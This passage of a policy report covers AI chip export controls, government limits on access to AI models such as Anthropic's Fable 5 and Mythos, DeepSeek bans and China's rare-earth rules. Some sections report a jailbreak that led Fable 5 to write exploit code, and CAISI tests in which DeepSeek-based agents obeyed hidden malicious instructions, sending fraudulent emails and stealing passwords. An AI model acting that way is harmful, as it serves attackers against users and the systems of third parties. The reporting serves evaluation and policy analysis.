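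Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past contracts "contestable", and National Law Review treats them as retroactive. A court might well side with companies that relied on BIS's 2009 guidance, because for three years BIS did not tell them that the 2023 rule covered renting. But a Malaysian operator would take a considerable risk by suing BIS, because it now needs a BIS licence for every new advanced chip. BIS will take public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

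### Singapore and Malaysia respond

Singapore's government has been defending the country's reputation since early 2025, when Nvidia's accounts drew attention to Singapore. Customers billed there provided 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024, but a Singaporean minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that chips physically delivered to the country made up less than 1%. He said international companies often pay through a regional office and have the goods sent elsewhere.

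Both figures can be right, and neither shows how many chips went to China. Billing in one country and delivering in another can be innocent, but it makes it easier for a reseller to hide the real buyer. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that had gone to Malaysia. Prosecutors alleged that the men had lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. They used fraud charges because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

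After the November rule, a government spokesperson said Singapore did not condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws. Singapore has also begun talks with Washington about trusted access to chips for its companies, according to CNA.

Malaysia has more to lose, since it built the most data-centre capacity in the region and some of the demand came from China. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. The government said it would "not tolerate" illicit trade through Malaysia (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*). In November 2026 it began checking whether companies had re-exported imported chips, and it plans to tell data centres not to serve the seven companies that BIS listed with Megaspeed's case.

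Malaysian data centres will also have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two could expose a good deal of smuggling. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 10,000 chips in use need around 20 megawatts. A data centre that imported that many and uses only 4 megawatts would have to explain the difference. The comparison would not flag a data centre that rented all 10,000 chips to Alibaba, because the chips would still be using power there.

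### The Chip Security Act and location verification

Inspectors can compare shipping records with the servers in a building, but smugglers can prepare for a visit. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. The prosecutors alleged that the group had set out non-working replicas for inspectors.

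As introduced, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips be equipped with location verification before export. Licence holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version. In early December 2026, supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill.

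The most practical method of location verification does not use GPS, which works poorly indoors and is easy to fake. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

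Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip 4 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays could cause false alarms by making a chip seem farther away than it is, but they can't make a chip in Shenzhen seem close to Singapore.

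A smuggler could defeat the test by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in another device in Johor, but this would be difficult if the chip protects its key well. Disconnecting the chip so that it never replied would be much easier. BIS would then know that the chip was missing but not where it was. It could still investigate within days and stop the buyer's next order. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software for customers, so the basic technology exists.

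Opponents worry that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location to an American company. China's regulator had already questioned Nvidia about tracking when it summoned the company over the H20. The version of the act introduced in 2025 would not require a remote off switch, but it would have the government study further security mechanisms, and buyers might reasonably expect an off switch later. Location checks also would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, since chips that Alibaba rents in Johor would correctly report being there.

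### Whether grading by country catches the right risk

BIS had some reason to single out Southeast Asia. Most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the past two years passed through the region, according to Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted by CNA. Singapore and Malaysia have export control laws, but Thailand has not fully implemented its system and Indonesia has no dedicated law. All four countries face the same licence requirement, although officials can consider these differences when they review applications.

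A data centre's location is a poor guide to whether Chinese customers are renting its chips. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Japan through a company called Datasection. Japan is a close American partner and is not one of the five countries. The worldwide limit would apply to this kind of arrangement because it depends on who uses the chips, so BIS would not need a list of countries if renting were the only concern.

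The list is easier to justify as a defence against smuggling, but it leaves open the gap that the Diffusion Rule was meant to close. A front company that can't get a licence in Malaysia could buy chips in India, at least until the commerce secretary adds India to the list. The exemption for American companies leaves another gap, because a company like Hao Global, which was based in Texas, could import chips into Malaysia without a licence if its supplier filed monthly reports. Those reports alone wouldn't show that the chips are still there, though BIS could compare them with electricity use or location checks.

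The five-country requirement will delay honest buyers, such as telephone companies and research institutes, that want to own their chips. Hendrichs expects companies with Chinese links to wait months. Lenders had put some Malaysian projects on hold even before the rule came out. The rule will affect companies that rent from American cloud providers less, so it is likely to send business to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The American government may welcome this, but Southeast Asian governments that hoped to build their own AI industries have reason to resent it.

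A better test for smuggling would be whether a buyer can show that its chips are still installed. A Malaysian data centre with regular location checks and matching electricity records is a smaller risk than an Indian one that nobody has inspected, yet only the Malaysian one now needs a licence for each delivery. BIS could instead add the Malaysian operator to a list of approved buyers, as it did for some companies in the UAE. Singapore's talks on trusted access could lead to a similar arrangement.

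## AI models: who may use them, and whose models are banned

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough chips may still want to use a model trained by someone else. The leading American developers refuse to serve such companies, and for 18 days in June 2026 the US government barred nearly all foreigners from two new models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Governments also restrict Chinese models. Several have removed DeepSeek from official devices, and Italy and South Korea acted against its app for the general public.

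### Country lists

Most people use a model through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse access to anyone.

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists 188 places. It omits China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. The list does not simply follow American export law, since OpenAI serves Haiti and Eritrea, which are under a US arms embargo. Anthropic's list in 2025 was shorter and left out Afghanistan, Myanmar and Sudan, all of which OpenAI serves. Google's list for its Gemini API omits mainland China, but Google suggests that developers in unlisted places try Gemini through its cloud platform, Vertex AI, so companies there may still be able to use the model.

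OpenAI checks where users connect from and how they pay. Its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says that a payment method from an unsupported country will lead to a block, and that travellers may still see an error after returning home from such a country. But a user in Shanghai can often pass a location check by routing the connection through another country.

Models that a developer blocks in a country can also remain available there through resellers. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, but Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said eligible customers in China could still use them through data centres abroad.

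### Anthropic's ownership rule

A location check cannot stop a Chinese company from opening an office in Singapore and signing up there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route by barring organisations that are subject to control from places such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in unsupported regions. A company with a 45% Chinese shareholder falls below that threshold but could still be barred if that shareholder controls it.

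Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their employees want. It also feared that such companies would use Claude's answers to train competing models. The second reason is commercial as well as strategic, but the rule also cost Anthropic money. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on its revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

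The rule is part of Anthropic's terms of service, not a law. A customer that hides its owners risks losing its account, but Anthropic has no power to inspect company records in Singapore as a government might.

### Mythos and its first foreign users

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software security flaws to release to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That month, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government before the expansion and that each new member had to meet its security requirements.

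Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times obtained a partial list of their countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Twelve of these 14 were partners under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, and the other two, India and Switzerland, were in its middle group.

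The United Kingdom is the clearest example of a foreign government with early access. Its AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5, before the launch on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The order of 12 June 2026

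Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

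A nationality test catches different people from a test of location or ownership:

| User | Location test | Ownership test | June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| German engineer in a German company's Shanghai office | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Singaporean engineer in Singapore whose employer has a Chinese parent | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| American engineer in California whose employer has a Chinese parent | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
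| French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic in San Francisco | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

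Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but other researchers can repeat this kind of test on public models. If the result holds, foreign intelligence services could already get from other models anything that the order stopped them from getting through this jailbreak.

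The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds, a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The second ground concerns countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to Canadians and Japanese too. The order also treated access over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's advice since 2009. Even the Diffusion Rule had controlled only the export of model weights.

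Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026) also asked whether unrestricted open models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation process the law requires for emerging technologies. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

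Commerce eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and allowed access for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing them.

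### The government's part in choosing users

The White House had described a gentler approach ten days before that order. Its executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rejects "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model with advanced hacking abilities before other "trusted partners" receive it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). They may also choose those partners together with officials, and Mondaq points out that this gives the government a say in who gets a model early.

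OpenAI went through a version of this process before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group, the first such request from Washington before a launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 government-approved companies took part. OpenAI said only that it had shared their names with the government. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from global partners and from people who defend computer systems.

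The framework was ready by August, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some secrecy makes sense, because developers could use a published test of hacking ability to stay just below the threshold. It is harder to see why the rules for choosing partners need to be secret.

### Bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app became one of the most popular in the world in January 2025, and governments began restricting it within days. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China.

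| Place | Legal basis | Who it affects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | EU data protection law | Everyone | DeepSeek's handling of personal data |
| Taiwan, January 2025 | Cabinet rules on products that endanger cyber security | Government bodies and critical infrastructure | Data leaving Taiwan |
| Australia, February 2025 | Direction under the government's protective security policy | Federal government systems and devices | Data collection and exposure to foreign government orders |
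| South Korea, February 2025 | Personal data law; ministries' own security rules | New downloads by anyone; ministry computers | Data transfers without consent |
| United States, from January 2025 | Orders by states and agencies; the annual defence act passed in December 2025 | Official devices; Pentagon systems | Espionage and data security |

Italy and South Korea used similar laws with different results. The Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it kept it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

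In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads while the privacy regulator investigated, but existing users could keep using the app. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, including the text of users' questions, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped that transfer, revised its privacy policy and returned to Korean app stores in late April 2025. The suspension lasted about ten weeks and led to better protection for Korean users, which a permanent ban could not have achieved.

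Bans on official devices are easier to justify. An Australian official who pastes a draft policy into DeepSeek's website may be giving it to a company that Chinese authorities can order to cooperate, and the official can use another model instead. Australia did not need proof that China had read anyone's data to decide against taking that risk.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published the fullest official evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results apply to the models and not the app.

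The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber security. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar performance.

CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions, and some sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords in the simulation. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models.

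The hijacking result matters most to a company deciding whether to use the model, because an outside attacker could cause this harm without any ill will on DeepSeek's part. The result probably reflects how much work each developer had put into safeguards, which can change with the next version. The Commerce Department also promotes American AI abroad, so other governments have reason to repeat the tests. The figures are for models from 2025 and are weak evidence about those that DeepSeek or Alibaba offer now.

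In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau checked five Chinese chatbot apps for 15 signs of poor data security, such as demanding a user's location or collecting screenshots. Alibaba's Tongyi showed 11 of these signs and DeepSeek showed 8, the fewest of the five.

### Open weights

DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a university in Milan can download R1 and run it on its own computers. No data goes to China, and the Italian order does not apply, because it concerns what DeepSeek does with personal data. Microsoft likewise offered R1 to customers on its own cloud in January 2025 but did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app.

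Running the model locally removes the data transfer problem but leaves the weaknesses that CAISI measured, which are in the weights. Users can change some of these weaknesses by retraining the model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Limits on who may use a model abroad stop working once its weights are public. OpenAI does not serve China, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which people in Shanghai can now run. A developer cannot check the location of a user who never contacts its servers, and it cannot recall copies already made. Governments had similar trouble controlling the spread of encryption software in the 1990s.

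Withholding a model therefore works only until someone publishes an equally capable one. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Chinese developers have typically trailed American ones by about seven months, which fits that forecast. Even a delay that short is useful to Project Glasswing, because its members can repair software before attackers get similar tools.

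### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also gain from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers often do this openly with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to generate about 800,000 examples and trained smaller open models on them. One of these, based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 72.6% of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

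The dispute is over distilling another developer's model against its terms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might make. This helps to explain why blocking one account at a time doesn't work well. An ownership rule gives Anthropic grounds to close such accounts, but Anthropic first has to find out who is behind them.

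Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account records, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the three companies' models improved. DeepSeek has denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages in its training data probably included AI-written text. Distillation is also limited because the copying developer needs a capable model of its own to start from and can learn only from the answers to the questions it asks.

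### Users, allies and dependence

The June order caused problems for people who posed no threat. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many companies had built the models into internal tools and automated systems, where an employee might use one without knowing it. If Anthropic had restored access only for Americans, an employer with foreign staff would have had to find every tool and system that used the models and control who could use it.

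The order also shut out some of the people best placed to make the models safer. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute had spent weeks looking for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards, and most of them are foreigners under American law. Some of the Anthropic researchers assigned to fix the weakness that worried the Commerce Department are foreigners too. The ban would have protected against Chinese and Russian intelligence services just as well if it had exempted allied governments' testers and Anthropic's employees from the start.

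Foreign companies and governments now have to plan for losing an American model overnight. They can sign up with a second developer, but the most likely alternatives are also American, and Washington could restrict them in the same way. If they run an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody can switch it off, but many of the strongest open models are Chinese. A European bank that worries about another order from Washington therefore has a reason to install a model that its government may not allow on official computers. Clear exemptions for allies would weaken that reason, but in August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

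## China's own controls on foreign chip and AI industries

Chip factories and toolmakers around the world depend on Chinese metals. Since 2023 China has built a licensing system for these metals that copies much of the American export licensing system. It has also blocked a Dutch chipmaker's exports from China and made Meta give up an AI company it had already bought. The United States suspended one important rule partly because of these measures, but still tightened its chip controls in November 2026.

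### Metals in chips and chipmaking machines

AI processors are mostly silicon, but the equipment around them needs other materials. Gallium compounds are used in efficient power supplies, radio chips and some lasers, and germanium is used in optical fibre, infrared lenses and some fast chips. China supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. It was also the dominant producer of refined germanium that year.

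Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. They are not especially scarce, but separating them is difficult and polluting. Their most important use is in strong permanent magnets. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help these magnets keep their strength when hot. A lithography machine relies on magnetic motors to move a wafer quickly and stop it within nanometres of the right place. Chip factories also use rare earths in sputtering targets, pieces of material that a machine bombards to knock off atoms, which then coat a wafer.

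China's share of the rare-earth supply chain grows at each step from mining to magnet production. It produces about 69% of the world's rare earths and has 85% of the processing capacity, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) gives 91% for refining and 94% for magnets. A new mine in Australia or the United States therefore does little to reduce dependence on China if its ore still has to be refined there.

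### From licences to a ban

In August 2023, ten months after the first American chip controls, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. It later added antimony, which goes into flame retardants and some specialised chips. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines, China banned sales of all three to American buyers. The ban also covered superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond for cutting and polishing. A separate clause barred exports to the US armed forces of any item with both civilian and military uses.

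A ban on exports to a single country is easy to evade. Reuters found in 2025 that American imports of antimony compounds from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply in the months after China's ban. China therefore had a diversion problem much like the one the United States has with AI chips in Southeast Asia.

In April 2025, after Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country. Delays in licensing threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

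### The October 2025 rules

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry issued six notices on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, required foreign companies to get Chinese permission for certain sales between two other countries. China had never before used its export licences this way, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*.

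Notice 61 covers magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium, parts that contain such magnets, and sputtering targets made with any of seven rare earths. A foreign-made item needs a licence if listed Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1% of its value. Suppose a German company makes a $10,000 motor for ASML, using a magnet that contains Chinese dysprosium:

$10,000 × 0.1% = $10

The German company needs Beijing's permission to send the motor to the Netherlands if the Chinese rare earths in it are worth $10 or more. A complete lithography machine costing $200 million would have to contain $200,000 worth of them to reach the same threshold, so the rule affects parts much more than whole machines. It is also unclear whether the rule covers whole machines, because its list names only materials, parts and modules, but the declaration that sellers must pass on to buyers also mentions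 items that "can be used independently".

Officials would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, and for any use that might improve military capabilities. They would decide case by case on items for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the machines and materials needed for either. The German motor would need this case-by-case review if it was for a machine that makes such chips. Officials would also decide case by case on items for research on AI with potential military uses. The notice does not define these uses, and almost any general-purpose model might qualify. The notice could affect a data centre through the magnets in its hard disks and cooling fans, though finished AI processors are not on the list.

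The same day, China put 14 foreign organisations on its Unreliable Entity List, as Squire Patton Boggs note. One was TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found TSMC's die inside a Huawei processor.

### Chinese and American claims compared

The law firm Crowell & Moring matches Notice 61 to two American rules, one based on the American content of a foreign product and the other, the foreign direct product rule, based on the technology used to make it. The American entries below come from BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, except the one on subsidiaries.

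| | China's Notice 61 | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of the item | Controlled American content worth more than 25% of the item, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries; no minimum for some chipmaking machines |
| Technology | Made with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or making magnets | Made with listed American technology or software |
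| Factory equipment | No equivalent | Made with essential equipment that is itself a product of listed American technology |
| Destination | Anywhere outside mainland China | Varies by product and buyer |
| Subsidiaries | Refusal in principle if a listed company holds 50% or more | Same licence requirements as the listed owner at 50% or more, under a suspended rule |
| Paperwork | Sellers must give the next buyer a declaration | A model certificate, which is optional |

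The Chinese content threshold is 250 times lower than the usual American one. The difference is smaller for chipmaking, because the American rules set no minimum for some machines bound for China. The American rule on factory equipment also applies much more broadly than Notice 61, since it can cover a Taiwanese factory's entire output of AI chips. Notice 61 applies only to items that contain Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology.

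The larger difference is that American chip rules mostly require licences for sales to China or to places from which chips might reach it, while Notice 61 would have required them for trade between the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United States. Applicants would have had to tell Beijing who was buying which parts and for what purpose, giving it a detailed picture of its rivals' supply chains even if it approved every sale.

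The ministry presented the notices partly as a reply to an American rule issued ten days earlier, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025).

### The affiliates rule and the truce

That American rule, the affiliates rule, extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. Before the rule, a listed company could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary with a different name. According to The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*, stakes add up, so a business is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. A listed company that owns only 45% of a business does not bring it under the rule, even if it controls the business through board seats.

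Under the affiliates rule, a seller who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest applies to the customer, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*.

Trump responded to China's October notices by threatening a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. He and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended the October notices. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

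Notice 61's rules for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December but never took effect. The licences China introduced in April 2025 and its ban on sales to the American military stayed in force.

### Two more months

The suspensions were due to start expiring in November 2026. In September the two governments agreed to extend the truce by two months, and on 9 November both published extensions. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) covers the American extension, and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* covers the Chinese one.

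| Suspended measure | Suspension began | Suspension ends |
|---|---|---|
| China's October 2025 notices | 7 November 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| US affiliates rule | 10 November 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | 9 November 2025 | 27 January 2027 |

A week after the extensions, the United States released its rule on remote access and chip sales to Southeast Asia. China's foreign ministry called this "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures" in response, according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The ministry's complaint applies equally to Notice 61.

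Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week. Their summit there with Vladimir Putin on 19 November produced no new agreement on rare earths, tariffs or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). China still extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports five days later, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The next day, Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before the truce expires.

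China can restrict supplies even while the suspensions last. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the White House said China would address American concerns about mineral shortages. China said only that its controls were lawful and that it reviewed applications for civilian use, according to Texas Public Radio's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). In November American officials still complained that magnets were arriving too slowly. Under the April 2025 rules, Chinese officials can put pressure on a foreign buyer without refusing a licence, because a delay can be enough to stop a production line.

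### Nexperia

Nexperia, in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that switch and regulate electric current. A car can contain hundreds of them. Nexperia's owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the US Entity List since December 2024, so the affiliates rule would have applied to Nexperia too.

On 30 September 2025, the day after the United States issued that rule, the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, citing economic security. An Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and gave an administrator control of Wingtech's voting rights. Court records showed that American officials had told Dutch diplomats in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to be exempted from the American restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

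China responded on 4 October by stopping exports of Nexperia's finished chips. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its European output to China for packaging, so the block cut off a large part of its supply. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. China eased the block in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. But the court's measures against Zhang and Wingtech remained in place (Jacobs, *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*).

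Nexperia has in effect split in two. Its Chinese units stopped obeying headquarters in October 2025 and have been approving Chinese wafer suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. The Dutch side planned a $300 million expansion in Malaysia and aimed to get 90% of its production from outside China by mid-2026.

Chinese and Dutch courts have issued conflicting orders. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries for three years. In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

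Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials appointed by the Dutch court are looking for investors to take a stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says it rejected a proposal from the officials that would have left it with the Chinese operations and a minority share of the rest, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. A settlement that divides the Chinese assets cannot close before August 2029 unless the Dongguan court lifts its freeze.

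The export block probably helped get the Dutch government's order suspended, but Wingtech did not regain control of its company. The Netherlands kept Wingtech from controlling the European factories but lost control of the Chinese ones.

### The anti-sanctions law

Wingtech has also sued Nexperia and three of its executives in China for 8 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion. It accuses the executives of helping to enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Netherlands. That phrase comes from China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which bans organisations from carrying out such measures against Chinese companies or citizens and lets the targets sue for damages. The government can also freeze the assets of people and organisations involved in foreign sanctions, refuse them visas and forbid anyone in China to deal with them.

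The law puts more pressure on foreign companies than the EU's Blocking Statute does, because many of them have factories in China that a Chinese court can seize. But China has good reason not to use the law against the companies it needs most. ASML and TSMC both turn down Chinese orders because of foreign export rules, and if China punished them, Chinese factories could lose the machines, repairs and older types of chips they can still buy.

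In August 2026, during the truce, China put six organisations, none of them a major chip company, on its countermeasures list for assisting American sanctions over forced labour in Xinjiang. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* reports that China also tightened controls on drone parts for the United States the same day.

### Keeping AI technology and staff in China

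China also restricts the export of know-how. In 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a veto over any sale of TikTok that included the app's algorithm. In 2023 it banned exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets. Another of the October 2025 notices, now suspended, would have required licences for passing on rare-earth technology by almost any means. These include hiring, teaching, consulting and joint research, according to Pillsbury. The notice resembles the American rule of October 2022 that restricted Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories.

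Reports of travel limits on AI staff are harder to confirm. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The government has published no general travel ban for AI workers, so it is unclear how many people the limits affect.

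The best-documented case concerns Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and programming. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its Beijing staff, partly to attract American investors and buyers. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion.

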